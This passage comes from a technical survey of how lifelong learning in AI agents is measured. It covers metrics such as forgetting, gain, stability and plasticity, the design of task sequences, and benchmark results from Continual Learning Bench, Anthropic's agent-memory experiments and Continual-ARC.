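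The definition of forgetting also varies. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) defines it for coding agents using the best score up to the moment the agent learned the task, ignoring any later peak. In the example from Chaudhry and colleagues, this would give 0.2 instead of 0.3. Results from two papers that use the same name for a metric are therefore comparable only if their formulas also match.

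### Gain

For an agent, the most direct test of learning is to run it on the same sequence with and without its memory. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference "gain". One run lets experience accumulate, and the other, the stateless baseline, wipes the memory before each attempt. For attempt t,

gainₜ = score with experienceₜ − stateless scoreₜ.

A hard request is hard in both runs, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Gain uses the same subtraction as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer, but applies it at every attempt in the sequence. It also needs far fewer tests, since two runs of 120 tasks take only 240 attempts. But gain doesn't show whether the agent has forgotten an earlier task unless that kind of task comes up again.

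Agents with different baselines have different room to improve. Normalised gain divides the average gain by this room, called headroom:

normalised gain = (score with experience − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score).

Suppose one agent's score rises from 0.80 to 0.82 and another's from 0.40 to 0.60, with a maximum of 1. The first gains 0.02 out of a possible 0.20, or 10% of its headroom. The second gains 0.20 out of 0.60, or 33%. The first agent is still the better one to use, but the second has learned more from its experience. Wołczyk and colleagues' formula has the same form as this ratio, which education researchers had used to compare physics courses.

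Normalising can exaggerate small differences near the maximum. An agent that goes from 0.95 to 0.96 captures 20% of its headroom, though the change may be due to chance. The result also depends on the maximum, which may be unattainable. In one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Even an ideal learner would probably fall short of 100%, because the maximum requires answering every question correctly with no exploratory queries, including the first question, when the agent knows nothing about the database.

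A high gain can also come from a poor baseline. In another task, agents estimate patients' survival from 20 clinical studies. Of the 12 systems tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad for its observations had the highest total gain, 0.80, and the lowest total score, −0.78. Its stateless total was −1.58, while the same model without a notepad had a stateless total of +0.58. An empty notepad may have worsened the model's estimates, or the baseline run may have been unlucky. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but each stateless baseline only once. Their margins of error for total gain are the same as those for total score, so they don't include uncertainty in the baseline.

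They also report a normalised score that uses GPT-5.4's stateless score as a fixed baseline for every system. This score reflects how good an agent is as well as how much it learns, so a weak system can't look good just by starting badly.

### Stability and plasticity

Two agents can have the same gain for different reasons. One may adapt quickly to each new situation but carry little over to the next, and another may adapt slowly but keep what it learns. Asawa and colleagues separate the two by dividing each task into variants, stretches during which conditions stay the same. The stability part of normalised gain comes from the first attempt in each variant, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. The plasticity part comes from the other attempts, when it has had some feedback on the new conditions. Each part is

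share of attempts × average gain in those attempts / headroom,

and the two add up to the normalised gain.

Suppose the shop's agent handles five refunds under one payment system and then five under another. Its stateless score is 0.40 on every refund, so its headroom is 0.60. With experience, it scores 0.40 on the first refund, 0.60 on the first refund after the change, and an average of 0.70 on the other eight. The two first attempts are 20% of the refunds and gain 0.10 on average, so stability is 0.2 × 0.10 / 0.60, or about 3%. The other eight gain 0.30 on average, so plasticity is 0.8 × 0.30 / 0.60, or 40%. Normalised gain is the sum, about 43%.

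The stability part is small here partly because it covers so few attempts. Even perfect scores on both attempts would bring it to only 20%. In the benchmark's poker task, which has 120 hands and changes opponents four times, the stability part depends on five hands per run, including the first hand, when the agent has no experience to carry over. Plasticity doesn't measure only new learning, since knowledge from an earlier variant can still help on the second or third attempt in a new one.

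Joshi and colleagues define stability and plasticity differently. Stability is 1 minus forgetting, and plasticity is the average score on each task just after the agent has learned it. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. The shop's agent in the matrix has a stability of 0.875 and a plasticity of 0.73, which combine to 0.80. But an agent that scores 0.80 on everything from the start and never learns gets a higher combined score, 0.89, because its stability is 1 and its plasticity is 0.80. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* similarly criticizes plasticity scores for being high for any strong learner, whatever the training method.

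### Learning curves and costs

Plotting a column of the matrix gives a learning curve for one task, which shows when learning happened, unlike a single number. The curve for refunds rises from 0.40 to 0.70, then falls to 0.60 and 0.50. More frequent tests can reveal temporary losses that tests at the end of each task would miss. *ARROW* therefore also records the lowest score that each earlier task reaches while the system is learning later ones.

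A curve of an agent's scores as it works takes less work to produce but is harder to interpret, because later tasks may differ in difficulty from earlier ones. In *SWE-Bench-CL*, the coding tasks generally run from easy to hard, so an agent's scores could fall even as it learns. Plotting the stateless scores on the same chart solves this problem, since the distance between the two curves is the gain at each point.

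Experience can also make an agent faster without making it more accurate. The database task measures this by scoring a correct answer as 1 minus the fraction of the 15 allowed queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer as 0. An agent that remembers the layout of the tables and answers correctly with one query scores 0.93, while one that needs three queries because it has to rediscover the layout scores 0.80, even though both answers are correct.

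Some efficiency measures don't show learning. Joshi and colleagues divide the median time of successful attempts by the median time of all attempts. If experience halved the time of every attempt, this ratio would stay the same. Comparing times or steps with those of a stateless baseline would show the improvement. The comparison should also include the cost of maintaining the memory, which can exceed what the agent saves by using it. Asawa and colleagues report the total cost of each run in dollars, including memory maintenance.

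Combining accuracy, transfer and resource use into one score makes methods easy to rank, but the ranking depends on how the measures are weighted. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues compared a network that simply kept training on new images, with an average accuracy of 0.38, with one that retrained on all the images so far, which averaged 0.72. When seven measures, including memory and computation, had equal weights, both networks scored about 0.51. When accuracy counted for 40% of the total, the retrained network scored 0.62 and the other scored 0.55.

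## Why is lifelong learning harder to test than performance on single tasks?

Researchers can test an agent on single tasks if they have tasks and a way to score the results. Lifelong learning is harder to test because they must also make sure that the task sequence contains something to learn, that the agent didn't already know it, and that any improvement came from experience. A badly built sequence often still produces scores that look reasonable.

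### High scores without learning

*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a long series of database tasks and varied how many of its own recent successful trajectories each agent received as input. Qwen2.5-32B solved 82% of the tasks with no trajectories and 71–77% with 1 to 32. Llama-3.1-8B solved 19% with none and 78% with 64. Ranking the two by their best scores would put Qwen first, although only Llama did better with experience.

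Comparing each agent with its own stateless baseline shows how much it gains from earlier tasks, but not if the model already solves nearly everything without them. Asawa and colleagues say this is why SWE-Bench-CL, a benchmark of coding tasks, has no results for the strongest models. Its pass-or-fail score leaves them too little room to improve.

### Sequences with nothing to learn

Joshi and colleagues made SWE-Bench-CL by arranging 273 tasks from an ordinary benchmark into eight sequences, one for each software project. When they compared pairs of correct fixes, the tokens found in both fixes made up, on average, only 11% of the tokens found in either. Agents with a memory of earlier tasks did about as well as agents without one, or slightly worse. This result means little, because the testing software didn't fit the new sequences. Pass rates were mostly below 8.5%, so the memory filled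 up with failed attempts.

Two fixes can also share no code but still rely on the same knowledge, such as how to run the project's tests. In the Django sequence, half of the tasks may depend on others because they change some of the same files. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much an agent could learn from such a sequence, so if memory doesn't improve performance, the cause may be either the memory or the tasks.

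How much a memory method appears to help can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, turned ten existing datasets into sequences and found that their memory method helped more where the tasks resembled one another. The correlation between similarity and improvement was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method helped a lot with household and planning tasks and much less with competition mathematics, so a researcher who tested it on only one dataset could overestimate or underestimate how much it helps in general.

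### Recall and learning

Many memory tests check whether an agent can find a fact. In LoCoMo, the agent answers questions about a conversation of around 9,000 tokens. LongMemEval uses longer, artificial conversations that the harness can deliver one session at a time. An agent could do well on both without getting better at any task.

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced a broader test called MemoryAgentBench. The harness feeds the agent a long text in pieces, with an instruction to memorise each piece, and then asks questions. The test covers four abilities:

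| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Accurate retrieval | Answer 300 questions about five dialogues of about 355,000 tokens each |
| Test-time learning | Read bank customers' messages sorted into 77 categories, then sort new messages |
| Long-range understanding | Summarise a novel |
| Selective forgetting | Read a fact and later a contradictory version, then answer from the later one |

Sorting new messages comes closest to learning, since the agent can't look up the answer. But the agent learns from examples that people have labelled, not by trying something, seeing the result and trying to do better next time.

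Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference between recall and learning with the equation 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0. An agent with good recall can repeat the solutions it found last week, but it has learned from the experience only if it can apply the same formula to a different equation.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) separates four stages at which memory can fail. The memory has to preserve the experience, and the agent has to access it, use it, and get a better result by doing so. Questions about stored text mostly test the first two stages. The shop's agent might correctly state that a card refund can't exceed the card payment, then refund the next customer's full £40 to the card anyway. Recall tests can still help explain why an agent failed to improve, because they can rule out a lost or unreachable record.

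### The order of the tasks

The order of tasks in a sequence can change which method performs better. Wei and colleagues compared ExpRecent, which reuses recent experience, with ExpRAG, which retrieves similar experience, on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. When the tasks ran from easy to hard, ExpRecent succeeded on 48% of them and ExpRAG on 37%. When they ran from hard to easy, ExpRecent succeeded on 47% and ExpRAG on 51%. Wei and colleagues think successes on hard tasks carry over better to other tasks.

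Scores also depend on whether similar tasks are grouped together. With GPT-4o-mini, Qiu and colleagues' memory system scored 44.1 on tasks grouped by type and 39.6 on the same tasks shuffled together. The shuffled score rose to 41.6 when the harness held back new trajectories and stored them in batches of five from the same kind of task. A shop's customers don't arrive sorted by problem, so a grouped test would probably overstate how well such a memory works there.

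Averaging results over several task orders helps, and Asawa and colleagues varied the order between some of their runs. But some sequences have only one sensible order. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) mentions FutureSim, in which agents forecast world events from news that arrives in date order. Shuffling the news would reveal events before the agents had to forecast them.

### Testing without teaching

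Retesting agents on earlier kinds of task takes many attempts, even at long intervals. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents only at the start and after every 50 tasks. One of their sequences has 150 tasks about three databases, with 50 separate test tasks for each database. Measuring what an agent learns from that sequence takes four rounds of 150 test tasks, which is 4,800 attempts at eight attempts per test task.

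An agent that can write to its memory during a test will also learn from the test. Even reading from memory can change it. In *Generative Agents*, for example, each retrieval resets a record's recency score. Researchers therefore have to test a frozen copy of the agent, as Chen and colleagues did, and discard it afterwards.

Testing a frozen copy of the agent measures what it has kept, but not how fast it could recover what it has lost. An agent that has half forgotten how to handle refunds might need only one rejected payment to relearn how to handle them. In a frozen test, it would look the same as an agent that had to learn the task from scratch.

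### Remembered answers

If a task comes up twice, an agent may succeed the second time by repeating its earlier answer. The MemRL experiments had this problem because they made ten passes through each set of tasks. Changing the names in a task doesn't prevent it. If "Ana" becomes "Ben" and everything else stays the same, "£25 to the card and £15 to the voucher" is still the right answer, and the agent can pass without having learned to look up the payment. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) checks for such copies by standardising the labels in its programming tasks and confirming that no two tasks are then identical. It also measures the final memory on tasks kept separate from those used to track progress.

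Shortcuts can also hold back improvement over several rounds. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) studied methods that automatically improve an agent for command-line tasks. Gains built up from round to round only when the method included regression control, which protects against losing earlier results. Wang attributes this to regression control discouraging shortcuts that didn't generalise.

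### Feedback that users don't give

Most benchmarks tell the agent whether it succeeded. *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) limits feedback to one bit, correct or incorrect, because full answers are hard to obtain in practice, and compares this bit to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat applications. But its agents receive feedback after every task, based on the benchmark's own answers. Real users often don't press either button, and they may approve of a wrong answer.

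In *Evo-Memory*, some agents did much worse when their memory stored failed attempts as well as successes. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, Gemini 2.5 Flash with ExpRAG succeeded in 59% of tasks in the main experiment, but only 25% when failures were also stored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same on ALFWorld, at 74% and 76%, but fell from 46% to 27% on ScienceWorld. A harness can keep failures out of memory only if something identifies them. An agent can judge its own work, as in *ReasoningBank*, but it will sometimes be wrong.

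### Three conditions for a task sequence

Asawa and colleagues set three conditions that a sequence must meet before they count improvement on it as learning.

A test of lifelong learning first needs headroom, which means that any agent's early scores should be well below the maximum because the agent lacks knowledge it could not have picked up in training. That knowledge could be a shop's private rule about vouchers, but not the grammar of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, because a better model will already know it.

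The second condition is that the tasks share hidden structure. In the database task, a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent isn't told these facts, but once it works them out for one question, it can reuse them on later ones.

Third, the agent needs feedback from which it can infer the structure, such as error messages, failed tests or the outcome of a prediction. If the shop's payment system accepted every refund and only the accounts department saw the mistakes, the agent would have no way to discover the rule that the tasks share.

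Asawa and colleagues conclude that chaining tasks from ordinary benchmarks can't produce a sequence that meets all three. Benchmark designers choose tasks that are varied and independent, and that test what a model already knows. The team instead built each sequence from scratch and asked two or three specialists to check whether the work was realistic, whether early discoveries would help later, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. Each round of checking took a specialist about two hours on average.

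The conditions are sound, but headroom depends on the model, so researchers have to check it again whenever a stronger model appears. A sequence designed around a hidden rule tests what an agent can learn in a favorable setting, so it doesn't show how much the agent would gain in a job where one task has little to do with the next.

### Early benchmarks

StreamBench was among the first attempts to test agents over a long series of tasks with feedback. Wu and colleagues took seven existing datasets of 750 to 2,147 tasks each, shuffled them, and scored agents on the whole series. They repeated the experiment with five different shuffles to check that the results didn't depend on one order. The table shows some of the main results as percentages. All rows except the last are averages over three inexpensive models of the time.

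| What the model receives | Database queries (BIRD) | Programming (DS-1000) | Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | Questions on documents (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 29.6 | 37.7 | 52.9 | 48.5 |
| A few fixed examples with correct answers | 30.4 | 33.3 | 61.0 | 53.1 |
| Its most recent attempts, right or wrong | 30.4 | 33.8 | 55.1 | 51.4 |
| Similar past attempts, right or wrong | 32.0 | 35.5 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
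| Similar past attempts, correct ones only | 35.3 | 41.3 | 70.6 | 54.8 |
| The same, with three models taking turns and sharing a memory | 36.4 | 43.1 | 83.5 | 55.2 |

Storing only correct attempts worked better than storing all of them. On HotpotQA, fixed examples (second row) account for 4.6 of the 6.3 points separating the best single-model memory from no memory. Any example shows a model what kind of answer to give, so comparing memory with a baseline without examples overstates its benefit. A fairer baseline would include a few fixed examples.

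In medical diagnosis, agents with memory scored almost 10 points higher than agents given fixed examples. There are only 49 possible diagnoses for 1,764 patients, so a new patient will often have the same illness as one in memory, and the agent may succeed by copying that diagnosis. This is useful, but it is closer to consulting old cases than to learning how to diagnose.

LifelongAgentBench, from May 2025, builds in relations between tasks, which shuffled datasets leave to chance. Zheng and colleagues labelled each task with the skills it needs, such as sorting the results of a database query or changing a file's permissions. They selected 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 tasks that involve searching a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. To measure how closely two tasks are related, they calculate the fraction of each task's skills that the other also needs,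 then take the harmonic mean of the two fractions. If one task needs four skills, another needs two, and they have two in common, the fractions are 0.5 and 1 and the result is 0.67. The agent does the tasks strictly in order.

Their main experiment tested experience replay, in which the harness adds the agent's latest successful trajectories to its input. These are the shares of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B solved:

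| Trajectories replayed | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Operating system | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | – | – | – |

The dashes mark runs that failed because the computer ran out of memory. Replay helped in all three environments, but longer inputs eventually stopped helping or did harm. The gain in the operating-system environment is small, even though Zheng and colleagues left out tasks of fewer than nine commands, on which early trials showed little benefit from replay.

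Most of the large database gain came with the first four trajectories, and the next 60 added only five points, so the gain probably isn't mostly accumulated skill. Common failures in the benchmark include breaking the required format and never submitting an answer, and a few solved examples of any kind would help with both. The skills tested are also ordinary SQL and command-line operations that models have seen in training, which leaves strong models less room to improve, though Llama-3.1-70B still rose from 0.81 to 0.90.

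To handle long inputs, Zheng and colleagues split the trajectories into groups, had the model answer once with each group, and chose the final answer by vote. With 16 database trajectories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.61 when given all of them together and 0.75 when given one at a time. The average input shrank from 17,874 tokens to 2,888, but the model had to produce 16 answers instead of one. The improvement is also uncertain, because the same model scored 0.75 in the main experiment with 16 trajectories and no groups.

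### Comparing many memories on the same sequences

*Evo-Memory*, from November 2025, compares more than ten kinds of memory under the same conditions. In each case, the agent searches its memory, attempts the task, learns whether it was correct and updates the memory. Wei and colleagues also added their own method, ReMem, in which the agent can stop at any point to prune or reorganise its memory.

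Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 24% on four interactive environments with the basic harness and 78% with ReMem. Much of that difference does not come from memory, since the model reached 57% with ReAct, a standard harness in which it reasons before each action but has no store of procedures. It reached 63% with ExpRAG, which uses simple retrieval, and only 49% with Agent Workflow Memory. ReMem also lets the model think for extra rounds before it acts, so even its 21-point lead over ReAct may not all come from experience. Running ReMem with its memory wiped before each task would separate the effect of experience from that of the extra thinking.

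On single questions, such as mathematics problems and science exams, the same model averaged 54% with the basic harness, 59% with ExpRAG and 58% with ReMem. In those datasets, answering one question gives the model little it can use on the next. *Evo-Memory* covers a wide range of memories, but how much its tasks have in common depends on the datasets it uses.

### Controlling what the tasks share

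More recent benchmarks use tasks that are deliberately related. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a simulated household agent first practises basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and then faces longer ones that combine the same actions, such as tidying a room. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of five office assignments, written by more than 50 professionals, in which knowledge from earlier assignments is useful in later ones.

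Most benchmarks test either memory for how to do tasks or memory for a user's preferences, but an assistant needs both at once. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* introduces AgentMemoryBench, which tests both in one stream of coding, household, web and conversation tasks. Its five test modes separately measure improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and the handling of conflicting information. An agent that had improved at web tasks but forgotten its user's preferences would therefore do well in one mode and badly in another.

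Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, tested whether the design of the task sequence matters. They built two kinds of stream from coding, research and reasoning tasks. In a "compositional" stream, earlier tasks produce partial solutions, evidence or workflows that later tasks can reuse. For example, an agent might write a function that reads dates and later have to sort records by date. In a "naive" stream, nothing guarantees that earlier work will be useful. They also tested agents on tasks held out of the stream.

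The naive streams showed little difference between good and bad memory designs. The compositional streams showed a clearer difference, at least in how well the designs took up new knowledge. This supports the view that many earlier comparisons found small differences because their tasks contained too little that memory could use. Shu and colleagues report scores of up to 66.7% on a compositional stream of programming problems and 44.5% on a naive one, but the gap may simply reflect a difference in difficulty. Measuring how much of either score came from memory would require a stateless run on each stream.

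The naive streams are still useful for showing when memory doesn't help. On these and on the held-out tasks, memory often brought little benefit and sometimes made agents worse. A compositional stream can't easily reveal this fault, because reusing whatever the agent retrieves is usually the right choice. A shop's agent, for example, needs to reuse the method from Ana's refund when a customer has paid by card and voucher, but ignore it when the next customer asks about a lost parcel.

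## How much do current agents improve with experience?

In experiments from 2026, agents often did better with experience, but most gained far less than they could have. The best system in the broadest comparison achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement by keeping its whole history in the model's input. In later tests, newer models wrote more useful notes, but some harnesses stored the right lesson and then failed to show it to the model.

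### Six tasks that reward experience

Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues published in June 2026, has 301 problems in six sequences. They built each sequence to meet their three conditions: room to improve, shared hidden structure and informative feedback.

| Task | Length | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels have a transmitter, even one that is silent now |
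| Software repair | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the important code is and how to run the tests |
| Patient survival | 20 clinical studies | Which traits predict survival from a fictional disease |
| Database questions | 40 questions | How the tables are organised and what their columns mean |
| Poker | 120 hands | How each of three opponents plays |
| Sales forecasts | 12 years | How fast demand grows for each type of furniture in each city |

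The database task also tests whether an agent can discard outdated knowledge. After question 20, a migration changes the database, and the agent has to notice this for itself. The electronics tables gain a column of updated prices but keep the old price column. A column of review dates for musical instruments loses 30% of its values, and two new columns hold the year and the month. Another table gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some of its rows, and a new table replaces it. The outdated price column is probably the hardest problem to spot, because a query on it still runs and returns a believable price.

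### Keeping everything against choosing what to keep

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory. In the simplest setup, full history, the model learns in context with no separate memory. The harness keeps everything that has happened in the model's input and cuts it only if it outgrows the context window. With a notepad, the model rewrites its own notes at each turn and sees them at the next. Mem0 automatically extracts facts at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains its playbook of separate lessons. Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI, keep one long conversation and summarise it as it grows.

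The table shows the percentage of headroom that seven of the systems captured on each task, calculated from their total scores and the maximum for the task. A negative figure means the agent did worse with experience than as a stateless baseline. The last column shows the cost of one run through all six tasks.

| System | Radio | Software | Survival | Database | Poker | Sales | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
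| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 23 | 7 | 25 | 3 | 71 | 25.4 | $30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 6 | −13 | 44 | 7 | 65 | 23.9 | $39 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 11 | −25 | 75 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20 | 27 | −3 | 36 | −2 | 42 | 20.2 | $18 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 38 | 7 | −2 | 24 | −4 | 57 | 20.1 | $18 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 8.6 | $63 |
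| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 17 | 6 | −48 | 19 | 0 | 53 | 7.8 | $14 |

Full history with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, but nearly half of it comes from the sales forecasts. On the other five tasks it captured about 16% of its headroom. Its lead over Claude Code is well within the margins of error (3.6 points for full history and 5.7 for Claude Code).

Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history outperforms systems designed to manage memory. Their results support this for ACE, which cost the most of any system and gained little, and mostly support it for the notepads. They don't clearly support it for Mem0. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full history had almost the same average gain at the same cost, although full history had a higher total score. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the averages are slightly different, Mem0 has a gain of 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for full history.

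Full history keeps details that a notepad might lose. But the benchmark's sequences have at most 120 problems, and the history of an agent that works for months would exceed any context window. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are shorter than many real jobs.

### Where experience helped and where it hurt

Experience helped most when it gave the agent data that a stateless agent could not have. In the sales task, the agent must forecast five years of demand in three cities, but it sees only one store's sales for the past year, and the company discards older figures. An agent that saves each year's file can estimate growth from several years and stores, while a stateless agent has only one year of data from one store. In radio monitoring, a transmitter may fall silent for a long time, and only an agent with records of earlier scans has evidence that it exists. These gains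 come from keeping good records rather than from becoming more skilled.

The database gains were partly of the same kind. Without memory, an agent often failed a question and scored 0. Claude Code averaged 0.55 per question with experience and 0.21 without it.

Poker requires the agent to turn its records into a strategy. One opponent calls every bet, another folds unless its cards are strong, and a third bets aggressively and then becomes cautious. Bluffing works well against the second opponent but never works against the first. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) over the 120 hands, but it won 317 when the harness wiped its notes before each hand. It may have carried advice about one opponent into hands against another. The baseline with wiped notes comes from a single run, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but five of the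 12 systems did worse at poker with experience.

In software repair, most systems improved only slightly with experience, if at all, and four got worse. The bugs come from public projects, which the models may already have known from training.

No system learned much from the clinical studies. Each study records different traits under different column names, and the agent never receives a score for its estimates. In the fifteenth study of one run, the agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of them defined by traits that the study had not measured. The agent had seen data on many such traits in earlier studies, but it did not use this evidence. It decided that the 28 groups came from a different study's format and gave each one the same three survival rates.

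Asawa and colleagues also saw agents in the database task form a wrong belief about the tables early on and keep it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. This is especially damaging after the migration, when previously correct beliefs become wrong.

In the sales task, an agent made the opposite mistake and revised its forecasts too readily. After a round that scored 0.945, it concluded that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year for five years. That round scored 0.936, and the agent concluded that it had now predicted too few. Its next forecast rose from 321 to 580 over five years, or about 16% a year. It had eight earlier years to draw on by then, but it gave more weight to the latest result.

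Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from one set of conditions to the next but adapted less well to new information. ACE and full history with GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing, so nearly all their gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

### Newer models on the same database

Newer models have since replaced all of those in that comparison. The public leaderboard still lists only the original 12 systems, although other leaderboards on the same site include models from late 2026. Newer results are available for one of the six tasks, the database questions. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) describes tests of several generations of its Claude models on this task. The Chinese technology news service 机器之心 gives a detailed account of these tests in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026).

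The harness started a new session for each question and carried over only a folder of notes. After each answer, the agent was shown the correct one and could write a note for later questions. To write a useful note, the agent had to record the error, propose an explanation, test it, and state the result as a rule.

| Model | What its notes contained |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of untested guesses |
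| Opus 4.7 | One reference document, with some facts marked as checked |
| Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections of wrong ones |
| Opus 5 | Mostly tested rules, with the evidence for them, earlier answers and warnings |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering later questions |

The notes clearly improved, but the scores improved less steadily. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same as Opus 5 when all three had memory, but slightly higher when none did, so they gained slightly less from memory. Their scores may have been close to the best achievable in practice.

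Older models also often failed to use their notes. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, whereas Sonnet 5 did so about nine times in ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its explanations, its score nearly doubled.

More specific instructions could do harm. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. Correct answers also contain useful knowledge, such as which table holds the reviews, and this rule kept the agent from saving it. The result is consistent with the *ReasoningBank* experiments, in which lessons from failures helped when the agent stored them alongside lessons from successes. Anthropic now gives its strongest models only general guidance about when to write a note.

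### Four hundred notes against ten

Anthropic also had Claude models play the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which a player explores a map, catches and trains creatures, and wins badges. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Fable 5, from June 2026, had written about ten files and won four badges. 机器之心 and 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, both give nine files for Fable 5, while Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, gives ten, probably because 机器之心 lists one top-level file, global.md, separately.

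Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. The files went out of date as the game changed, and the agent spent more and more time on them. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth main folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine, and made no move in the game.

Fable 5 saved its current goals, routes and battle plans. It left out anything the game would show it again, such as the player's money and position, which are always on the screen. Opus 5.5 took a similar approach and finished the game.

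Even the newer model's notes could be questionable. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Fable 5 changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the rhythm after three failures. Catching depends largely on chance in this game, so the success may have been a coincidence.

The comparison doesn't show how many badges either model gained from its notes, because the published accounts give no results for either model without its memory folder. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have got further even without notes.

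### Correcting notes between sessions

To correct false notes, Anthropic offers dreaming, the job that rereads an agent's notes and transcripts between sessions. It introduced dreaming in May 2026 as a preview for developers (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).

In one *Pokémon Red* run, the agent had to cross a mountain from west to east. Near the western entrance is a ledge that drops the player back onto the earlier road. The agent used a nearby building as a landmark but recorded it as east of the mountain, when it was to the west. So when the agent left the building, it noted that it had finished with the mountain, walked the wrong way, and fell off the ledge. It fell three times in all, suggested stopping to avoid going in circles, and then retreated to an earlier town. It never reached Cerulean City on the other side.

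Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder that contained the false note. The model compared the note with the record of what had happened, found the error and corrected it. With the corrected folder, the agent went back through the mountain and reached Cerulean City. Anthropic chose this single case to illustrate the method, so it shows that dreaming can repair a false note but not how often it does.

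Dreaming can also produce new material. Anthropic gave Opus 5 about 350,000 internal files from a software company it had bought and had it build a wiki, a set of linked pages that summarise a subject. Using only the wiki to answer 25 questions, the agent met 13% of the grading criteria after two building sessions and 48% after 128. Searching the files without the wiki reached 53%, while using both reached 61% and took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, points out that building and maintaining the wiki takes extra computation.

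A wiki was most useful when the answers were spread over many files. On 24 questions about company mergers, the agent scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search. The wiki gave no clear gain on a task where single files contained most of the answers. Another agent turned ten documents into 68 pages that were 1.77 times as long as the originals, which saved no reading. These wikis hold facts from existing documents, so these experiments test semantic memory rather than learning from the agent's own attempts.

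### Rules that return with new puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether agents keep a skill and use it again after a break. It used ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow. A program can generate any number of new grids for the same rule, so an agent can't succeed by repeating an old answer.

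The agent meets 25 rules eight times each, in short bursts separated by gaps of about 30 puzzles. Each puzzle is labeled with an identifier for its rule. The agent can request up to eight demonstrations and make up to eight wrong attempts, with a one-point penalty for each. The penalty for an unsolved puzzle is 16 points. When a rule returns, an agent that remembers it perfectly can solve the puzzle without a penalty.

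After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze the agent and gave it 100 new puzzles with the same rules and 100 with rules it had never seen. The table shows, as a percentage, how much less it spent than the same agent with its memory wiped. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and GLM-5.3 Flash is a stronger one.

| Method | Familiar rules: Qwen | Familiar rules: GLM | New rules: Qwen | New rules: GLM |
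|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay old demonstrations automatically | 37 | 44 | −1 | −2 |
| Save a tested program for each rule automatically | 65 | 81 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent harness with its own memory | −1 | 25 | −1 | 0 |
| The same harness with expert guidance | 3 | 74 | about 0 | 7 |
| Train the model's weights | 57 | – | 29 | – |

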